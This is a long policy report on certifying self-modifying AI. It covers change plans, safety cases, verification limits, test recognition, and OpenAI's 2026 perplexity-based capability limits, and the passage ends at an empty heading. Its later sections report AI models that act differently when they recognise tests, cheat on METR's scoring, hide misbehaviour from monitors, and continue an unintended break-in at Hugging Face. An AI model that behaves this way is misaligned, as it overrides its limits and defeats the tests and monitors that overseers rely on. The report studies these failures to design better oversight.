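Certifying the organisation is more useful when combined with another method. A change plan, for example, is worth little if the company does not keep test data separate or record failed attempts. FDA must therefore refuse a plan for a device that needs full premarket approval, the procedure for the highest-risk devices, if the maker's methods or controls break FDA's quality rules. Under a 2024 regulation, effective February 2026, those rules consist largely of ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management in medical devices. The management-system standard makes the company more likely to run the tests properly, and the plan contains the pass mark that such a standard lacks.

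ISO/IEC 42001 has no such partner for most AI systems. A regulator or a large customer could create one by accepting the certificate only with test results for the model in question.

### Keeping a safety case up to date

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It begins with a main claim, for instance that the lung classifier is safe to use in a named group of hospitals. Several narrower claims, each backed by evidence, support the main claim, and the argument includes the reasons why they are enough together.

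| Claim | Evidence | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|
| The current version detects at least 90% of cancers | Test on scans the model has not seen | Every retraining |
| Patients at these hospitals resemble those in the test | Comparison of incoming scans with the test scans | A difference above a set limit, or a new hospital |
| Radiologists notice most of the cancers that the classifier misses | Trial with deliberately wrong outputs | A redesigned screen, or a much heavier workload |
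| The company can withdraw a bad version within an hour | Regular drills | A change to the software that distributes updates |

In this case the argument would be that the classifier misses few cancers, that radiologists catch most of the ones it misses, and that a version that performs worse than expected will not stay in use for long. If the radiologists' workload doubles, the company has to recheck the third claim even though the classifier hasn't changed. A certificate for the classifier alone would not reveal this problem.

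Bisconti and Galisai want providers to update the case when they retrain or adjust a model, or when the data flow or operating conditions change. To limit this work, a standard would have to specify what software can monitor continuously, what needs periodic structured tests, and which changes require a formal reassessment because they affect the system's purpose, risks or performance.

Evidence from live use can arrive too late. Afdideh and colleagues tested a detector that compares incoming patients with an earlier group, using data from two hospitals. It gave no false alarms on patients from the same hospital, but it recognised every batch from the other hospital only when each had at least 500 patients. A small hospital could take a year to see that many, though a busy one might see them within weeks. The detector also measures only whether the patients have changed, so it would miss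 a change in what the same signs mean, such as a new infection that looks like an old disease on a scan.

Official records do not fill this gap. In a study cited by Afdideh and colleagues, Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports of harm or malfunction involving AI devices in the FDA's database. They concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for judging the devices' safety, partly because a gradual decline in performance is not an "adverse event" and so nobody has to report it. The company therefore has to collect most of the live evidence itself.

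A safety case lets critics examine its reasoning, whereas a certificate only gives a result. A radiologist who doubts the third claim, for example, can challenge the trial behind it. But the developer usually writes the case and wants it to succeed, so someone independent needs the time to study it and the power to reject it. Bisconti and Galisai add that assessors need a common template and vocabulary to follow such arguments and dispute them. Standards bodies could write these, but it would take repeated trials across many products.

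In September 2026, OpenAI proposed extending safety cases to model development. Developers would have to make a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. Unlike a conventional safety case, which covers an existing system that assessors can test, this one would partly cover a model that further training has yet to produce.

A developer could justify keeping a certificate valid between checks with either of two claims. The first is that the model will not gain a dangerous ability before the next check. The evidence for this would be a forecast from earlier models and from tests of the unfinished one, and such tests can be unreliable. The second is that the developer's security and access controls would contain the model even if it did gain such an ability. This claim is easier to check because assessors can examine the controls before training resumes, but it becomes harder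 to defend as models get better at defeating controls.

The proposal's most valuable feature is that training would stay paused if the developer could not make its case, so the burden of proof would fall on the company that wants to proceed. The practical effect depends on who judges the case and what they accept as proof. If each developer judged its own, a company under pressure to release a model could fairly easily persuade itself that it had made its case.

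### Which changes can these methods cover?

None of the methods works equally well for all five kinds of self-change.

| Kind of change | Approved change plan | Certified organisation | Updated safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates by the maker | Good for the types of update on the list | Covers the release procedure | Good, with a revision for each version |
| Learning from data in use | Good within set limits | Covers who monitors the system | Good if problems show up quickly |
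| An agent's memory, tools and code | Partial, since it can limit tools but not test programs in advance | Weak, since the customer often assembles the agent | Partial, since it can rest on the agent's limits |
| AI doing part of the research | Poor, since there is no finished product | Good only under a stricter standard | Possible before each stage of training |
| Fully autonomous recursive self-improvement | None | Little once staff no longer understand the decisions | At most, grounds for stopping |

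Change plans are especially suited to systems that learn from data in use, since the company can set the pass mark once and apply it to every new set of weights. But companies have the least experience with this kind of change, because they lock nearly all AI medical devices so that they don't learn in use. The evidence that plans work comes mostly from updates that people prepared and released.

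An agent is harder to cover because it can write programs that nobody anticipated. A plan could allow the agent to store notes, forbid it to make payments and require a test before it connects to any new tool. A safety case could then include the argument that the agent can do little harm within those limits, whatever programs it writes. This argument would be valid only while the limits worked, and it would be less convincing for an agent with broad access to a company's systems.

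An assessor can still certify the developer when AI systems do part of the research, but ISO/IEC 42001 requires too little for this purpose. A stricter standard could specify when a person must approve an experiment or a stage of training, and a safety case could provide the evidence for each approval.

All three methods depend on a test that the system cannot alter, and fully autonomous self-improvement would remove that safeguard. The FDA can hold a company to its pass mark because the company needs permission to change the mark. If AI systems also wrote the tests and judged the results, the pass mark would offer protection only if people outside the process had fixed it and could still tell whether a model had met it.

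All three methods also need someone to foresee the type of change, although not the change itself. Nobody has to know what next month's lung classifier will look like, but somebody must have anticipated monthly retraining, either by writing a procedure for it or by making it a reason to reopen the safety case. Under FDA's sensible rule, a company that makes a significant change not covered by its plan will probably have to apply again. The rule works when a maker releases a new version, because the maker knows it has done so. But when an agent adds a tool to its own collection overnight, perhaps nobody will know that an application is due.

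## Can compliance be checked when a system rewrites itself or recognises the test?

Change plans, certificates and safety cases all need someone who can tell whether a system still meets its requirements. Sceptics doubt that anyone can, for two unrelated reasons. Mathematicians have proved limits on what any procedure can establish about a program's behaviour, and some argue that these limits rule out lasting certificates for programs that rewrite themselves. Evaluators have also found that AI models sometimes recognise a test or cheat on it. The mathematical results constrain standards less than the test results do, although they sound more final.

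### Rice's theorem

If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no general method can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. Rice (1953) proved this in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* for the sets of numbers that programs can list, and the same reasoning applies to other kinds of output. The theorem covers only behaviour, so anyone can still check whether a program has fewer than 1,000 lines, which is a fact about its text.

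The proof shows that such a method could do something known to be impossible. Suppose a checker could determine whether any program would ever order a payment to an unapproved account. For any program Q that makes no payments, we could write a new program that runs Q to the end and then orders such a payment. The new program orders the payment only if Q eventually stops, so the checker could determine whether Q stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs, so the checker cannot exist. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies the argument to AI. It supposes a checker that can determine whether any model's output is acceptable for every input, then constructs a model that the checker would judge wrongly.

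But the theorem does not rule out checking particular programs. Rice himself added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions", and *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) repeats the caution in a discussion of machine intelligence and morality. A standard can therefore avoid the problem of checking arbitrary programs by requiring developers to submit only designs that someone can verify. Some safe programs would fail this requirement because nobody could prove that they were safe. Their developers would have to simplify them, much as an engineer has to change a bridge whose strength nobody can calculate.

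### How far does this help with neural networks?

When a neural network processes one input of a fixed size, it does a fixed number of calculations and stops. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't rule out verifying it, but verification might take too much computation. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit has two states, so 50 units have up to 2^50 combinations of states, or about a quadrillion.

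In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of certain neural networks is NP-complete. In the worst case, the time every known method takes grows exponentially with the size of the network. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites this result and a harsher one from 2026, which shows that the memory needed to verify a simplified kind of transformer, the design behind language models, can also grow exponentially. Großmann concludes that nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use, but acknowledges that these are worst cases and that restricted systems may be much easier to verify.

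Engineers do verify small networks, such as those Katz and colleagues checked for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with 300 ReLUs each. An annual competition now compares verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, on 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers ran every tool themselves on standard hardware and used common file formats, ONNX for the networks and VNNLIB for the properties to verify. A standards body that wanted to write checkable requirements for small networks could therefore use an existing notation.

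A typical requirement is that small changes to an input must not alter the answer. For an image *x* and a maximum change *ε*, it reads:

for every *x′* with |*x′* − *x*| ≤ *ε*, the network gives *x′* the same label as *x*

A standard for an image classifier could demand a proof of this for a set of test images, though the proof would cover only images very similar to those. Frontier language models would be harder to verify because they are far larger than the networks in the collision-avoidance system. More fundamentally, nobody has written a comparable formula for "does not deceive the user", so the verifier would have no defined property to prove.

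Verifying the software around the model is more promising. Suppose an AI agent handles a company's invoices, and every payment order goes through a short program that compares the account with an approved list. Engineers can verify that this program blocks payments to unlisted accounts. That guarantee holds whatever the model does, provided that the agent has no other way to pay and cannot edit the list. The program would still allow a wrong payment to an approved account.

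For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance. Their description of this priority covers specific dangerous actions, such as copying data out without permission, and does not mention proving that a whole model is safe.

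### A proof for one version

When a system rewrites itself, a proof about the current version may not hold for the next. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, represents self-modification as a rule that turns one program into the next, and asks whether an algorithm could tell from a system's current safety certificate whether the system will still be safe after its next change. Staying safe through a change is a behavioural property, so Rice's theorem applies and no algorithm can do this for every system. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

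This is close to the sceptics' main claim, but it concerns certificates that carry over automatically from one version to the next. According to the same paper, someone could verify a fixed system at a single moment, though this may be impractical. A standard could therefore keep each new version out of use until it had passed its own check. Gumbau Mezquita calls such restrictions sacrifices because each gives up some generality, speed or exactness. A hospital or a bank would probably accept such sacrifices, but a company racing to build the next model might not.

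Some proofs also remain valid after a system changes. The one about the payment program still holds after the invoice agent rewrites its notes or gets a new model, because the proof does not depend on the agent's behaviour.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI system cannot do the checking, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would have to be just as general and would need a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. This assumes that checking takes as much ability as acting, but it often takes less. For example, a simple program can check a long mathematical proof that it could not have found.

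### Can a system vouch for its successor?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied a system that must decide for itself whether to build a successor. They imagined an agent that acts only when it can prove, in a formal system *T*, that the action serves its goals. The successor it is considering would also rely on proofs in *T*. If the agent approves the successor, the successor can approve a similar one, and the agents repeat like tiles on a floor.

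The agent can't foresee every proof that its successor will find. To trust the successor completely, it would have to prove in advance, for every statement φ:

if *T* proves φ, then φ is true

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this. It applies to any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If *T* can prove the sentence above for some φ, then *T* can already prove φ. A system that proved the sentence for every φ would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The agent can fully trust only a successor with a weaker system of proof, which in turn can trust only a still weaker one.

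Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this "Löbian obstacle" but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. The obstacle also depends on the demand for proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They also sketch the first results in which such agents keep their properties from one generation to the next.

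AI companies choose their next models through experiments and tests, so they have never relied on the kind of proof that Löb's theorem rules out. The theorem doesn't prevent an agent from proving particular facts about its successor, or outsiders from using a stronger formal system. A standard should therefore not allow compliance to rest on a system's general assurance that its successor reasons soundly, but it can still require evidence of specific properties.

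### Ashby's law

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby dealt in the 1950s with control instead of proof. His law of requisite variety concerns the number of different situations that a controller can handle. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V is variety, measured in bits, so eight possibilities count as three bits. D is the set of disturbances, R the controller's responses and E the outcomes that remain. K is buffering, the variety that disappears without any action by the controller. Suppose an AI system can go wrong in eight ways and its overseer has two possible responses. Without buffering, at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits of variety remain, or at least four different outcomes, so the overseer can't always produce the one acceptable outcome.

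The law of requisite variety may not rule out a short rulebook for a system that keeps acquiring new abilities. The popular form of the law, which says that a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances, does seem to rule one out. But Principia Cybernetica Web points out that this version leaves out K and "does not hold in general". For example, a bacterium can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. *The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) goes further and calls the law "a limited tautology" that may lead designers to overlook good options.

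Two of those options are familiar in AI. Cutting a system off from the internet is a form of buffering, because different attempts to send data out all fail in the same way. Shutting the system down is a single response that works for many disturbances. The law's derivation assumes that one response to two different disturbances leads to two different outcomes, but a stopped system does nothing in either case. An overseer can therefore manage with few responses, as long as somebody notices in time that one is needed.

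### Models that recognise the test

Noticing a problem depends on tests and monitoring, which become less reliable when a model recognises them and changes its behaviour as a result. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported with OpenAI in 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental OpenAI training run. Researchers usually look for it in a model's written reasoning, so they can miss cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't mention it there.

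The same collaboration trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding a rule violation from its user. Covert actions fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But experiments on the model's reasoning showed that awareness of being tested reduced covert actions and unawareness increased them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model getting better at recognising tests.

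A simple calculation shows how this can mislead an assessor. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of runs when it doesn't recognise the test, and never when it does. Then:

measured rate = 10% × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If the model recognises 2% of tests, the assessor measures a failure rate of 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate falls to 7.9%. A model that recognised half of its tests would meet a 5% pass mark without any improvement in real use.

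Evidence from 2026 suggests that a developer could cause this unintentionally. Großmann cites an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues fine-tuned models on texts that described evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. A published test standard is such a text, and developers train models on much of what is public. The experiment does not show how much a few standards would matter among all the other documents in a normal training run.

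A model that recognises the limits of a test doesn't always behave better. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. According to Großmann, METR called this a "misalignment incident", in which agents recognised that the attack was not intended and carried on. One agent's reasoning included the words "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it". The evaluation exposed the behaviour, but the attack harmed a real company.

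### One model, three results

METR ran into a different problem, cheating, when it measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Cheating in such tests usually means exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. The model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, came to 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated.

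Counting these attempts as failures gives the lowest figure, and counting them as successes gives the highest. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, with 40 honest successes, 30 successes by cheating and 30 failures. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the 30 dishonest attempts are left out. Success rates tend to fall slowly as tasks get longer, so differences of this size can greatly change the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

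If a standard set a limit of 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below it under one scoring method and above it under the other two. A customer who wants to know how much work the model can do should treat cheating as failure, but a regulator worried about dangerous abilities has reason to count it, because a model that finds a hole in the scoring has shown skill at getting around controls. METR did not consider the figures robust, and two of the three are far above the 16 hours at which it regards its tasks as unreliable. Agreeing on a scoring method would make results comparable, but reliable measurements would still require longer tasks.

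### Faults in the test

Tests sometimes mark a model's correct answer as wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model has to correct the code, and automatic tests check whether it has succeeded. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after hiring professional developers to screen the problems, with three reviewing each one. It soon became one of the main measures of AI programming ability.

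In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. In at least 59.4%, the automatic tests rejected correct solutions. A test may, for instance, require a function name that the task never mentions. That makes about 82 faulty problems, or one in six of the whole set, even if all the unaudited problems are sound. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

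A faulty test makes a model look worse than it is, while a memorised answer makes it look better. A model may also pass a faulty test by recalling the solution the test was built around. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could then reflect better memory instead of better programming.

OpenAI recommended replacing the old set with a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, and then found many faulty problems in that too. Both audits concern programming, where a computer can check an answer by running it. Tests for fairness or deception need much more judgement, so there is little reason to expect fewer errors in them. A standard that cites a test should therefore require regular audits of the test as well as of the models that take it.

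### How did regulators respond when cars recognised the test?

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised the official emissions test. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds while its steering wheel stays still. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure, and then turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, some of the diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

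Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had discovered the difference in 2014. They put portable instruments in a few diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit on most routes, although it passed in the laboratory. For more than a year the company blamed technical problems, and it admitted the truth only after regulators threatened not to approve its next models.

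The software was only part of the problem. In 2014 the same nonprofit estimated that the newest diesel cars from several manufacturers emitted on average about seven times the European limit on the road. Even without such software, a manufacturer could get this result by designing the car around the laboratory test.

The EU had begun work on an on-road test before the scandal, and made it compulsory for new models from September 2017. A car drives for 90 to 120 minutes in town, in the country and on a motorway, with the instruments attached. Its speeds follow no fixed pattern that software could recognise. At first, diesels could emit 168 milligrams per kilometre in this test, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80, but the EU later tightened the allowance. Since 2020, authorities have also had to check cars already on the market, and the European Commission can fine a manufacturer up to 30,000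 euros per car. The EPA also warned manufacturers that it would add tests of its own choosing. Later diesel models have emitted far less on the road.

### Does the remedy carry over to AI?

On-road testing worked partly because of features that AI mostly lacks.

| | Diesel cars | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the recognition | Engineers programmed it | It can emerge in training without anyone's intention |
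| What the tester measures | The amount of a gas, with an instrument | Often a judgement about harm or honesty |
| How often the fault appears | On nearly every journey | Sometimes once in millions of uses |
| What happens after the test | The car stays much the same | The system may learn, gain tools or help to build a successor |

A ban on programming a model to recognise tests would therefore miss most of the problem. The ban would have to cover the result, a difference between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use. An assessor could measure that difference on similar tasks. If an invoice agent hid errors in 0.4% of its tests but in 4% of a random sample of real jobs, the developer would have to explain the gap, whatever its cause.

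Testing in use also suits systems that change themselves, because a sample of recent work includes the notes and programs that an agent has written since its laboratory test. To protect customers' data and money, the tester can replay recorded jobs in a closed copy of the system with simulated payments. The replay has to be realistic, or the model may recognise that it is a test.

This method is weak for rare failures. If an assessor examines *n* independent jobs and finds no failure, the true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that a failure occurs less than once in a million jobs, the assessor needs about three million jobs without a failure. A system that changes every week may not do that many jobs between changes. Nobody should wait until a model is in use to find out whether it will help someone make a biological weapon. For such dangers, the laboratory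 test and the limits around the model have to be good enough before release.

Live monitoring can catch some of what the samples miss. It can check an action before it takes effect, or review it afterwards, which causes less delay but may be too late. Großmann cites research from 2026 in which monitoring became less reliable when agents knew about it, and earlier work in which training a model against a monitor of its reasoning could encourage it to hide misbehaviour. A standard could forbid developers to use the compliance monitor as a training signal, but an outsider would need access to the training records to check that they had complied.

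Limited access is AI evaluators' greatest disadvantage compared with the researchers in West Virginia, who needed only a car and their instruments. Anyone can pay to use a public model, but a paying user usually can't see its full reasoning, remove its filters or compare it with earlier versions. METR had much more access during its 11 weeks inside Anthropic, though the company then kept most of the best evidence out of the published report. A standard could specify the minimum an evaluator must be allowed to see and what it may publish, so that each evaluator wouldn't have to negotiate these terms with the company whose model it is testing.

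The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance. They ranked specifications for rigorous red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, second in cost-effectiveness. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells these services and helped design the research. The paper discloses this, and RAND, the research institute where several of the others work, asked its independent reviewers to look for bias. The ranking is still the opinion of a small group, and acting on it would create business for some of the people who published it.

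A standard for how to test could put several of these lessons into practice. It could require an evaluator to:

- publish the result under each reasonable way of scoring cheating
- state how often the model's reasoning mentioned a test, and compare its behaviour in those runs with the rest
- have someone else audit a sample of the problems, including some that models usually pass
- identify the exact model, filters, tools and memory that took the test
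- give the date or the kind of change after which the result no longer counts

These five duties do not depend on a particular generation of models, so they could last as long as a process standard while demanding more than most process standards do. They would not guarantee a correct result, because an evaluator could follow all five and still miss a model that recognised every test but never wrote this in its reasoning.

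Publishing a test also makes it easier for a system to recognise, yet standards bodies write documents for everyone to read. Volkswagen's software looked for the published pattern of the emissions test. The on-road rules suggest a compromise for AI. They specify what the tester will measure, how long the drive lasts and what counts as a pass, but leave the exact course of the drive open. An AI standard could likewise publish the method and the pass mark, while a trusted institute kept the test problems secret and replaced them after use.

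## Could developers agree on a measured limit for self-improving AI?

Between September and November 2026, OpenAI published three proposals for standards that the leading AI developers would share. In September it asked for common measurements, and in November it asked developers to agree on a limit to how capable their models may become and to stop there until people can monitor such models well enough.

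OpenAI had already suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that developers might collectively limit the growth of frontier capability to a set rate per year. It also expected that an international authority would eventually have to inspect the most powerful systems and require audits. The 2026 proposals are more precise about how to measure capability but much vaguer about who would carry out inspections.

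### Common measurements without a limit

OpenAI released *Building standards for the next phase of AI* on 21 September. According to Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, the release came just before a United Nations speech by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

The proposal is partly meant to make incident reports comparable across countries. If one country counted every escape by an AI agent from its test environment as an incident, and another counted only the escapes that caused damage, nobody could tell from their reports which country had the safer developers. OpenAI therefore wants common severity levels and reporting thresholds for incidents, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. It also wants shared measures of AI capability and of progress towards recursive self-improvement,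 and standards for human oversight of automated research. Some of the oversight rules would trigger an immediate review, according to *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom.

The existing network of AI safety institutes, which includes those of the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and India, would help develop these standards. Each government would then decide whether and how to write them into law. OpenAI said it was not asking for licences, compulsory reviews before release or approval of models. Twelve days earlier, Lehane had called on Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements, so the company does want some binding rules. The standards would define what counts as good evidence of safety, but a separate law would have to require developers to produce it.

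OpenAI said nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Its proposal set no level of capability or automation at which work would have to stop.

### Pachocki's single number

In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety requirements, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed a way to define such a requirement.

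Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, called a *token*, from an enormous collection of documents and code. The result is a *base model*. Further training and prompting then draw out particular abilities, such as answering questions or working as an agent. Pachocki wants to measure the base model by its *log-perplexity*:

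log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Here *n* is the number of tokens in a text and each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The three losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, 0.77, is the log-perplexity. A model that gave every token a probability of 100% would score zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity, or about 2.2 in this example, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

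OpenAI calculates its scores on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The middle column below shows each score as the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
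|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A later model, groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative capabilities, which he cannot name |

The differences in score look small for such large changes in ability, and the scale can't be used to predict which abilities will appear at which score. Pachocki himself says it was not at all clear in advance what these scores would bring. His forecast for 0.68 to 0.7 is an extrapolation from a few past models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi doubts that the step to 0.76 necessarily caused the progress in mathematics, since many other things were improving at the same time.

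Pachocki asks developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.7 range, and on how to attack the safety cases for them, by the time anyone first uses one. Pachocki also asks them to accept common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until the ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone.

OpenAI's chief scientist does not say where the first limit should be. He expects new capabilities in the 0.68 to 0.7 range, so a cautious limit would have to come before it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he also set no date. IBTimes' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Reuters found the proposal also leaves open what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it and who would verify it.

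### Does it matter who did the research?

Pachocki argues that perplexity can serve as a benchmark "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process". He reasons that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better base models, and that a base model has the same score whether people or AI systems designed it. Suppose one team takes two years to lower its models' score from 0.76 to 0.70, and another team's AI agents do it in two months. A limit at 0.72 would stop both, and nobody would need to determine how much of the work the agents did.

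This would avoid a problem with measures of automation such as Anthropic's index, which depends on judging who "leads" a piece of research. It also fits Pachocki's view of the danger. He thinks the usual focus on full automation misses a jump that could come earlier, when AI begins to make discoveries about pretraining. After OpenAI's models suddenly began to solve open problems in mathematics, he concluded that a similar "avalanche" in pretraining research was conceivable as soon as 2027. He attributes the steep improvement in OpenAI's scores during 2026 mostly to long-term research and computing power, but says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models.

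A limit of this kind could still apply if self-improvement became fully autonomous, because each new model would have a score even if the research procedure changed every week. Developers can also calculate the score during pretraining, before the model has tools or a chance to act on its own. The limit would work only if people outside the automated process kept the test text and could stop the training run.

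A measured limit would restrict models but not research. AI agents could run thousands of small experiments on models far below the limit and find better training methods that nobody was yet allowed to use at full scale. When the limit rose, or when somebody stole the methods, AI capabilities could jump. Zach Stein-Perlman raised this objection in the discussion below Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), a LessWrong forum post. He would rather cap developers' computing power, which would also slow the experiments.

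A cap on computing has the opposite weakness, because better methods get more out of the same computers. In October, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, told staff that the company had used a quarter of the computing to build a stronger base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. If he was right, a cap just high enough to allow OpenAI's training run would have let Microsoft use four times as much computing as it did. For this reason, a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, prefers perplexity to computing power as the measure. For AI that speeds up its own development, using both limits would restrict the research effort as well as the result, and would work better than using either alone.

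### A limit relative to people

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made Pachocki's suggestion company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles. The first is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

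These principles address different dangers. The thresholds concern models that people cannot yet monitor or align, so better safety research would let developers continue. The limit relative to people would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because Altman and Brockman think people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding.

They call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and want to use it alongside other evaluations. It could mark the thresholds, but it is a poor measure of how far a model exceeds people. The published scores include no human baseline, and a person's ability to guess the next token of OpenAI's code would be weak evidence of whether that person could supervise an AI researcher. The limit defined relative to people therefore needs a different measure, which nobody has proposed. Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose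 details "will matter a lot", in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the essay again leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. The essay appeared a few hours after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation on the pace of development.

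Altman and Brockman are clearer about why they want shared rules. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". It made such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. A company that pauses alone for two months falls two months behind an equally advanced rival, but if a shared rule makes both pause, neither falls behind.

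A shared limit works only if each company can see that the others have stopped. Without verification, OpenAI would know what its rivals had promised but would have to guess what they were doing. The September pause is imperfect evidence that companies need a shared rule, because OpenAI stopped without one. InfoCom relays a TechCrunch report that linked the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said it had decided to do so independently of any incident. Companies can evidently manage short pauses alone, but a limit that might last for years would cost them far more.

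### How have other developers responded?

Microsoft answered within a day. IT之家's *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议* reports that Suleyman said he fully supported OpenAI's openness and published a score of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, one of Microsoft's base models. He put it in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was unusually easy because OpenAI had let Microsoft use its private test set and both companies split text into tokens the same way. Microsoft is also a major investor in OpenAI, so its cooperation is little evidence of what more distant rivals will do. Suleyman committed Microsoft to publishing its progress on a common test set but did not announce a limit.

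Neither Anthropic nor Google had published a score when thezvi reviewed the reactions. Anthropic has said it prefers to evaluate what models can do, though thezvi complains that it has not named a concrete alternative. Anthropic may also have had a legal reason not to publish a score. It had recently sold shares to the public and was in a "quiet period" until 14 December, during which new statements about its business could expose it to lawsuits. In its prospectus, it had told investors that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

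Evaluators were more welcoming. METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits around, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Altman suggested that discussing perplexity could help developers keep their promise to establish safety standards under the White House Accord. So far, one close partner has shared a measurement, and no other developer has publicly accepted a limit.

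### The same prediction, two scores

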